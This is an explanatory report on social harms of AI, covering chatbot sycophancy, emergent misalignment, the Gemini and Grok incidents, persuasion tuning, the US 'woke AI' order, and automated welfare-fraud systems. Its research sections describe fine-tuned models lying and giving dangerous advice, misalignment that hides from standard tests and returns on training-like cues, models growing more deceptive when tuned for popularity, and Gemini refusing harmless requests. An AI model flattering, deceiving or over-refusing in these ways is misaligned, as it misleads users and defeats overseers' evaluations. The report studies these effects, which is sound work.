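Some users have reportedly been affected far more than a small change of emphasis would explain. A New York Times article described people sent "spiraling" by conversations with ChatGPT, and it prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode. Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues have since proposed a theory of such cases, which UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes as a mathematical proof that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational person into delusion. Such a proof shows what could happen under the model's assumptions, but not how often it happens in practice.

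The evidence on how often chatbots reinforce delusions is very weak. In an early version of their study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) referred to "isolated media reports" of the problem. With 500 million weekly users, a problem that affected one person in 100,000 would still produce 5,000 cases, enough for many alarming articles. Journalists also hear mainly about conversations that ended badly. Some people develop delusions without any chatbot, and some of them will now discuss those delusions with one. We cannot tell from individual stories which users would have stayed well without a chatbot.

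Online groups have also reportedly formed around chatbot personas, characters that a model appears to maintain across conversations. Such a group would be a cultural effect as well as a personal one, because its members can reinforce one another's beliefs. They may also mistake repetition for confirmation if they ask the same model similar leading questions and get similar answers, since all the answers come from one source. This mechanism is plausible, but a handful of visible groups is weak evidence of how many exist or how seriously their members take them, and some members may be playing a game.

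Evidence for a milder social effect is stronger. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. If other people come to seem like hard work, users may talk less with those who disagree with them. Sycophancy would then affect politics even if the chatbot never discussed it.

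### The case that chatbots moderate opinion

A chatbot can also expose people to facts and expert opinion that they would not have looked for. Someone who believes in a conspiracy theory may have heard only one side of it, and a chatbot can patiently explain the other. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) provide the best-known support for this view in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, where they found that talking with a chatbot lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

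That study used a chatbot built to change minds, and one with different instructions might argue just as persistently for the conspiracy theory. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites the study as evidence that people can engineer AI to persuade, but its own experiment is closer to ordinary chatbot use. The researchers gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, including how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making a final choice, and others decided without one.

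The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 SD smaller among those who used it. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

The chatbot probably moderated users' choices because even a flattering reply contained some arguments they had not considered. On questions with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed it to be more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank, and choices were neither closer together nor significantly further apart than without a chatbot.

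Moderation of this kind is not always an improvement. Questions of values may have no correct answer, and participants became more confident in their choices on those questions too. If most people consult chatbots with the same latent slant, their opinions could converge while the average opinion still shifts.

### Which effect is likely to win

The balance of information a chatbot gives affects users' views more than its friendliness does. Ordinary models have mostly supplied enough unwelcome facts to offset their flattery, while models that researchers instructed to validate people's political views made those views more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann found the same pattern in their experiment. Chatbots brought people's views together less on tasks where their first replies tended to be more supportive. The chatbots moderated opinion at least as much on subjective or moral questions as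 on objective ones, where experts can identify a right answer.

Competition could push companies towards more flattery if users reward it, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred a validating chatbot to one that challenged them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some agreement but tire of too much, which would explain both results. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, they found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

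The experiments on opinions used short conversations, whereas the reported delusions tend to involve people who kept talking to a chatbot. Participants who used AI at least weekly showed more moderation than others, which is mildly reassuring, but they chose how often to use it and may differ from the others in other ways. Experiments with a single conversation also cannot test what happens when a chatbot stores a user's opinions and draws on them for months.

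Developers have some control over how sycophantic a model is. Cheng's team has found ways to reduce sycophancy, and even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, according to Stanford (2026). But such a simple correction is also easy to undo, and GPT-4o went from tolerable to fawning in about a day.

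## Tuning changes that produce extreme or distorted output

OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic by adjusting a few reward signals. Developers often make other narrow changes, such as *fine-tuning* a finished model (training it a little further on a small set of examples) or rewriting a chatbot's system instructions. Either change can alter a model's answers on subjects unrelated to the developer's purpose, and some attempts to correct bias have gone wrong this way.

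### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and did not mention the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. In conversations unrelated to programming, it also praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

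How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two important controls from the original study. One model was trained on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, and neither became broadly misaligned. The educational control suggested that broad misalignment came from examples of an assistant quietly harming the person it was supposed to help, not from the flawed code alone. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that a model trained on the educational examples did misbehave when a question contained cues from its training,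 so this control is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That size threshold may apply only to fine-tuning on insecure code. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with just 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The two studies used different questions and graders, so their rates can't be compared directly.

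Researchers at OpenAI proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and looked for features that had become more active. One of these, which they labelled a "toxic persona", had a particularly strong effect. Adding it to the activity of the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced the bad behaviour.

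On this account, a language model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code could teach it a narrow rule about Python, but it could also strengthen a malicious character, which would fit the same examples and affect everything else the model writes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four other models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. Training a model to reply as a villain therefore seems to matter more than training it on text about villains.

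### Whether prevention works

Several remedies look effective on standard tests. After training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of the intended skill. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that preventing certain internal features from growing stronger reduced misalignment by up to 95%, although it returned when fine-tuning went on long enough.

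*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a stranger method. Researchers added an instruction to the training examples telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, then left the instruction out when they used the model. Misalignment fell substantially, probably because the instruction already accounted for the bad behaviour in the examples, so training changed the model's general character less.

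Dubiński and colleagues found that some of these fixes can hide the problem. They tested three fixes: inoculation, mixing harmless examples into the bad ones, and training on harmless examples afterwards. The models looked safe on ordinary questions, but misalignment returned when prompts resembled the original training material. GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code had a misalignment rate below 0.4% on the standard questions, but 25% when the same questions included cues resembling that material.

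### Political side effects of ordinary data

Companies are more likely to fine-tune a chatbot on material that only looks harmless than to knowingly train it to sabotage its users. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) studied this mistake in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. One of their datasets had 200 economics questions with answers that favoured free markets and low public spending. The answers were in dry academic prose, were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. After training on them, GPT-4.1 also moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left.

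The researchers asked each model eight open questions about various groups of people. Extreme views appeared in 28% of the answers from the right-leaning economics model and 51% of those from a model trained on 100 chats about music, written in the style of a conservative country fan. They appeared in none of the original GPT-4.1's answers.

The most realistic dataset contained only 50 questions about workplace matters such as hiring and performance reviews, with answers in the style of a human resources consultant who stresses systemic causes. On average, training on it shifted the model's politics about 90% as much as training on the left-wing economics answers did. A company could buy such a model to answer staff questions without thinking to test its views on crime.

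These shifts were smaller in Gemma-3, an open model from Google. GPT-4.1's partisan score moved only slightly on an independent set of opinion-poll questions, from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Most of the larger estimates depend on another AI model's judgement of what counts as left or right, though the pattern also appeared when the models chose between two options. Adding an equal amount of general-purpose training data halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one.

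The direction of a side effect can also be hard to predict. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to name Southern teams as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear liberal or conservative lean. Some of their explanations were nonsense, so part of the change may simply have been damage to the model.

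Graham and colleagues suggest a low-effort check before fine-tuning. Developers can put five of the training examples in the original model's instructions and ask it about unrelated subjects. This usually showed which way the model would shift, but it understated how far and missed some shifts.

### Google's Gemini image generator

In early February 2024, Google launched a feature in its Gemini app that generated pictures of people, and withdrew it about three weeks later. According to Gizmodo (2024), users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the software had apparently refused to draw white people. Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming" (Eastern Mirror, 2024).

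In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid past failures of image generators and to work for users worldwide. For instance, someone who asks for football players may want to see people of more than one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where showing a range of people was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless requests because it classed them as sensitive.

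A simple rule can reproduce the first fault. Suppose software varies the ethnicity of people in a picture unless the user specifies one. This works for "a teacher" and "a Black teacher". But a request for "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify an ethnicity either, so the software varies it, even though most of those soldiers were white. A test with everyday requests would miss this, because the rule fails only when the historical or cultural context implies an ethnicity that the user didn't state.

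Google admitted that Gemini had produced false pictures, had been tuned for diversity and had refused too many requests. It did not say how it did the tuning. It could have retrained the model or added words to users' requests before the model received them. Critics inferred hostility towards white people from the results. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and an overly broad rule would explain the pictures without any hostility. Raghavan did not explain in his post why nobody caught such a visible failure before the launch.

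### xAI's Grok in May and July 2025

Grok answers questions in public on X, so its failures spread quickly. In May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had violated company policy by changing Grok's instructions without authorization, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. If this account is right, the episode began as misuse by an insider, and the unanticipated part was that an instruction about one topic affected replies about unrelated subjects.

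The July episode followed changes that xAI made itself. On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the company updated Grok's published instructions over that holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism. It was also accused of insulting Turkey's president, and a Turkish court restricted access to its content, eWeek reports.

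xAI apologized and blamed a software update that had gone live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* explains, the update had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. For 16 hours they made it prone to echo posts on X, including extremist ones. The company said this was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). It removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

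Musk's explanations had a different emphasis. He first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In a 12 July post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through Grok's instructions, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the underlying model xAI had trained.

The posts, the published instruction and the apology are documented, but the cause of the posts is less certain. The antisemitic posts appeared within hours of the later update, which fits xAI's account better than the common inference that the earlier line about political incorrectness produced them. However, the two sets of instructions may have worked together, and only xAI could inspect the code. The statements by xAI and Musk do not necessarily conflict, because instructions can trigger extremist output only if the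 model is able to produce it, and models trained on material from the internet usually can.

Grok 4, released that month, had two further faults after xAI fixed the instructions. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and repeated the name. When they asked what it thought about an issue, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said, to match the company's view. xAI then added another instruction, that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

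### Moloch's Bargain

Gemini and Grok produced extreme or distorted output after their developers tried to influence how they handled sensitive subjects. Tuning a model only to be popular can also distort its output. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would beat a rival's.

Each task began with a real product description, candidate's biography or news article. The model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 different characters, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the method, which the table below covers, the model also learned to predict what the audience members would think of each message.

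The researchers measured success by comparing each tuned model with its untuned version, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for harmful content.

| Task and model | Win rate after tuning | Share of messages with harmful content, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
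| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Populist rhetoric 26.7% → 29.9%; disinformation 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric 23.0% → 25.0%; disinformation 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; encouragement of unsafe behaviour 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; encouragement of unsafe behaviour 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one campaign statement, a candidate who had been a "defender of our Constitution" became an opponent of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. In a post about a bombing, "at least 78" deaths became 80.

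El and Zou's best-known figures make the gains and harms look more closely linked than they are. Their summary pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, trained with a different method. The "vote share" is also a win rate against an earlier version of the same model. And the percentage increases start from low levels. The 40% rise in misrepresentation for Qwen, for example, would mean about 13 misleading pitches instead of 9 if it wrote one for each of the 1,024 test products.

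It is also unclear whether the models won the contests by being dishonest. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The models may have learned a livelier style that sometimes led them to invent details.

The experiment's main limitation is its simulated audience. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the tuned Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated figure. They did not do this for elections or social media. Real customers can also discover that a "silicone" watch case is not silicone and return it, and real voters hear rebuttals and have party loyalties. The experiment tested only a single choice between two messages, so it probably overstates how well deception would work over time. It is better evidence that training on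 popularity alone does nothing to discourage deception.

### The US order on "woke AI"

Audits that found left-leaning answers and episodes such as the Gemini pictures gave politicians a reason to intervene. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order argues that ideological bias can make AI output less accurate, and calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies responsible. It cites as an example an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings.

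The order applies to large language models that federal agencies buy and does not regulate what companies sell to the public. It sets two requirements, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs. Read strictly, that would not cover a latent slant, because nobody introduces it intentionally.

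Carrying out the order has taken more than a year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued its guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, new contracts must include the two principles, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where feasible.

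The rules reached standard contract language only in the autumn of 2026. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had objected to an earlier draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, and some of the objections were to its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA made some of the changes industry groups wanted and set 19 October as the starting date (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued its own contract templates a day later. They give a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to break the rules (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*).

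The political dispute is over who decides what counts as bias. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protecting accuracy, and Gemini's pictures are a case in which a diversity measure did make output false. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". The order can be accused of replacing one slant with another, because it demands neutrality while condemning one side's ideology by name. Vendors also have a financial reason to avoid offending the administration, since they may have to pay to remove a system if an agency cancels the contract for non-compliance.

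The rules may also miss less visible failures. OMB's guidance can require vendors to disclose their system instructions and fine-tuning, which would probably have exposed a line telling Grok to be politically incorrect. Disclosure would be less useful against a shift like the one Graham and colleagues produced with 50 answers about workplace policy, because the answers look harmless and the effect appears only when someone asks the model about something else. A vendor with three weeks to answer a complaint may well choose the quickest remedy, which is to add a line to the instructions, and not have time to test what else it changes.

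## Automated government decisions that became political crises

Governments use automated systems, often to save money or catch fraud, and these can cause political crises. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority, using a system that combined machine learning with human review, falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud. In Australia, an automated scheme that used simple arithmetic, with little human involvement, demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it.

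### Why most flagged families may be honest

When fraud is rare, even an accurate test flags mostly honest people, because there are so many more of them. Suppose 1% of 100,000 families commit fraud, and a test catches 90% of fraudulent families but also flags 5% of honest ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent families and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. Of the 5,850 flagged families, 85% are honest.

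The result depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all families who commit fraud. If that share were 3%, the same test would flag 2,700 fraudulent families and 4,850 honest ones, so 64% of those flagged would be honest. For most flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest families.

A Danish algorithm looks for people who have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. Fortune (2024) reports Amnesty International's finding that 90% of the cases opened because of it were not fraudulent.

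A wrong flag does little damage if it leads only to a phone call, but it can do a great deal if it stops a payment or if the people who check the flags also make mistakes. If reviewers in the example recognized every fraudulent family but wrongly confirmed a tenth of the honest ones, 495 honest families would receive repayment demands, more than a third of all the demands sent.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

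The Dutch state helps parents pay for childcare, and about 583,000 households received this benefit in 2020, according to the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits office used a risk model to choose which new or changed claims for childcare and rent benefit its staff would check by hand.

The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) explained the model in a letter to parliament. Staff trained it on thousands of correct and incorrect claims to find which features were associated with errors. For instance, errors were more common when parents paid only a small share of the childcare costs. Each month, the model gave every claim awaiting payment a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

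For childcare benefit, the inputs included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the claimant had a partner and how far the family lived from the childcare. Another input was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen, and lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score. Officials had added the citizenship input partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians, and partly because staff had found more mistakes in foreigners' claims. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

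The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2022) wrote in a later letter that foreign nationality alone could never get a claim selected. But the model also used the age of a claimant's citizen service number to estimate how long they had been in the country, which was a second indicator of nationality.

A high score delayed the payment. Existing claimants kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase, and new claimants sometimes waited several months for their first payment. A reviewer checked the claim without knowing its score or why it had been selected, and could ask for documents. If the family did not send them, or the office failed to record them properly, the family could wrongly lose money.

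Until the end of 2019, staff also applied the law strictly. They could stop and reclaim a family's childcare benefit if some information was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. A family that had received €10,000 but left €200 of its own share unpaid could be told to repay all of it.

Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, were falsely accused of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, and some into poverty.

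The broadcaster RTL and the newspaper Trouw helped to bring the affair to light by reporting suspicions that the benefits office had profiled people with a second nationality, as Computable describes. The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with complaints and appeals. In July 2020, the office abandoned the model permanently, and the regulator concluded that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator later fined the finance minister. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

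### What the model contributed

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes the false accusations to racial profiling in the model's design. The ministry's own analysis partly supports this. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among the about 79,000 people whom the model selected between 2014 and 2019 and staff then checked by hand. The ministry said this was partly because poorer families receive larger benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

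However, the model only selected which claimants to check. The law and the officials who applied it turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. Random checks under the same rules would also have ruined families, though a more varied group of them. If the rules had been more lenient, the model would still have singled out poor and foreign claimants, but the harm to them would mainly have been delays and paperwork.

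The model also predicted errors, which included honest mistakes as well as fraud, so flagging a parent who had misunderstood a form counted as a correct prediction. A more accurate model would have flagged more such parents, and they would have been punished under the strict rules.

Officials made matters worse by using the scores for other purposes. The benefits office passed them to teams that investigated fraud and used them in an inquiry connected with terrorist financing. In December 2021, the ministry told parliament that some of these investigations had not used the model, but it had to correct that statement four months later.

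The ministry was describing its own failure. It analysed who was selected but did not establish who was falsely accused, so its figures cannot show how many of the 35,000 parents got into trouble because of the model. Officials had an early warning in 2013, when the deputy national ombudsman questioned the use of citizenship and concluded that the rules did not discriminate by design but could do so in practice.

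### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not need machine learning, compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Where the two differed, it could divide the annual figure evenly across the year and treat the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$400 a fortnight (a rate invented for this example), she appears to have been overpaid by A$300 in each of those 13 fortnights. The software calculates a debt of A$3,900, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

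This error was predictable. An expert who wrote a report for the royal commission explains in The Conversation that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours, and that students' earnings are especially uneven because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

*Fearful and forceless* (Jones) reports that the scheme unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That is about A$4,000 per person. According to The New Daily (2023), the government actually recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and agreed to an A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

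Automation turned a bad method into a national crisis. According to Information Age, officials removed people from existing procedures and aimed to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. LSJ reports that the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016. At one fifty-second of that rate, the same error would have reached fewer than 400 people a week, and staff would have had more opportunity to notice that the debts were wrong.

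The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found in 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), one had intentionally misled officials during the preparation of a cabinet submission in 2015, and the other had misled the ombudsman in 2017. Ignorance of how the arithmetic worked therefore explains only part of the harm. The NACC cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister.

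The Dutch case gives reason to doubt that putting people back into the process would have been enough. A reviewer protects claimants only if the rules allow the reviewer to excuse a mistake or overrule the software. Australia now uses a tool to decide how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, but assessors are not allowed to correct it. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research organization, criticized this arrangement in a November 2026 report covered in Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

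### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government knew about these failures and tried to avoid them. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain, and used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes.

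The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city dropped some inputs at the council's suggestion, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

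Early tests of Amsterdam's original welfare fraud model showed bias against foreigners despite the missing inputs. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several ways of measuring that bias.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
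| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and to Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. No realistic model can satisfy all four measures if the groups differ in how often their applications have problems. In the earlier example, the test flagged 5% of honest families at both fraud rates, but 85% of flags were wrong when the rate was 1% and 64% were wrong when it was 3%. If those were the rates for two groups in the same city, the test would be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

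Amsterdam decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all people in each group. Its data scientists gave less weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made serious errors, and more weight to such cases among Westerners. In tests, most of the gap between the groups disappeared. The city also found the model 20% more accurate than its caseworkers.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and neither result held up. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding cases worth investigating. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

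The model probably flagged too many people because of its training data. More than half of the past cases in that data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the score needed for a flag could have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men, a 22% gap would mean about 26 extra women were wrongly flagged, which chance could produce in a pilot of this size.

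Smart Check shows that careful design and pre-launch tests are not enough, since the model passed its tests and then failed on live applications. But the pilot revealed the failure, and the official in charge acted on it before the system could affect many more people. The city went back to its caseworkers, who had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objects to the project itself because he doubts that anyone can legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do.

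### Trust and votes

These cases provide little evidence about lasting effects on trust in government. The Dutch ministry's letters and the Lighthouse audit cover who was selected and how often the models were wrong, but not trust or votes. Marc van Hoof, a lawyer who has helped Dutch welfare recipients for decades, described mutual distrust between the government and the people, but he was talking about a welfare system that had been investigating claimants intrusively since long before it used algorithms.

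Election results are no clearer. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again two months after his cabinet resigned, and Australia's governing coalition won the 2019 election while Robodebt was still running. The coalition lost in 2022 to Labor, which had promised a royal commission into Robodebt, but voters had many other reasons for their choice.

The Dutch model's records might allow a better test. Because staff checked only as many high-scoring claims as they had time for, families just above and just below each month's cut-off should have been very similar. If those just above later trusted the state less than those just below, or voted differently, the checks would be a likely cause.

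## How shared AI tools make writing and culture more alike

A shared AI writing assistant can do harm that none of its users notice, because it may improve every draft while making the drafts more alike. This loss of variety in what many people write, make or think is called *homogenization*. Experiments have found it in short stories and in essays about food and festivals, but the effects are mostly modest, and few studies have checked how long they last.

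### Measuring variety

Counting the kinds of story people write is a poor measure of variety if nearly everyone writes the same kind. The *effective number of options* allows for this. If pᵢ is the share of people who use option i, then

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next writer's choice is. With ten equally common types of story, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, and the effective number is 10. If 70% of writers use one type and the other 30% split evenly among the other nine, the entropy falls to 1.27 and the effective number to about 3.6. All ten types still exist, but two stories picked at random would be of the same type half the time, up from a tenth.

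The answer depends on how someone sorts the stories into types. To avoid sorting, many researchers use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have almost nothing in common. It is hard to say what counts as a high score, and researchers have disagreed about this.

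### Why one model gives many people similar answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and chatbots usually favour the likelier ones because unlikely words can make text incoherent. Suppose 30% of the stories a model learned from end with a wedding, and nine other endings share the rest equally. Setting a common control called temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model chose whole endings this way, weddings would rise from 30% to 62% of its stories, and the effective number of endings would fall from 8.6 to 4.4. Real models choose word by word, so the effect on whole stories won't match this calculation exactly. Each user still gets a good ending, and only someone who reads many of the stories will notice the repetition.

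Training on people's ratings can narrow the choice further. It can turn raters' slight preference for weddings into a strong one in the model, just as it can amplify a slight political tilt. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found another possible cause in the reward models that stand in for human raters. They collected 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended requests and had 25 people rate each answer. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating much less closely when the answers were ones people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will make the chatbot favour that answer.

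Part of that drop is automatic, because when ratings hardly differ, there is little variation for any score to match. Jiang and colleagues also did not trace the sameness of chatbots' answers to this fault. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites more direct evidence, from work in which models showed less conceptual variety after this kind of training than before it.

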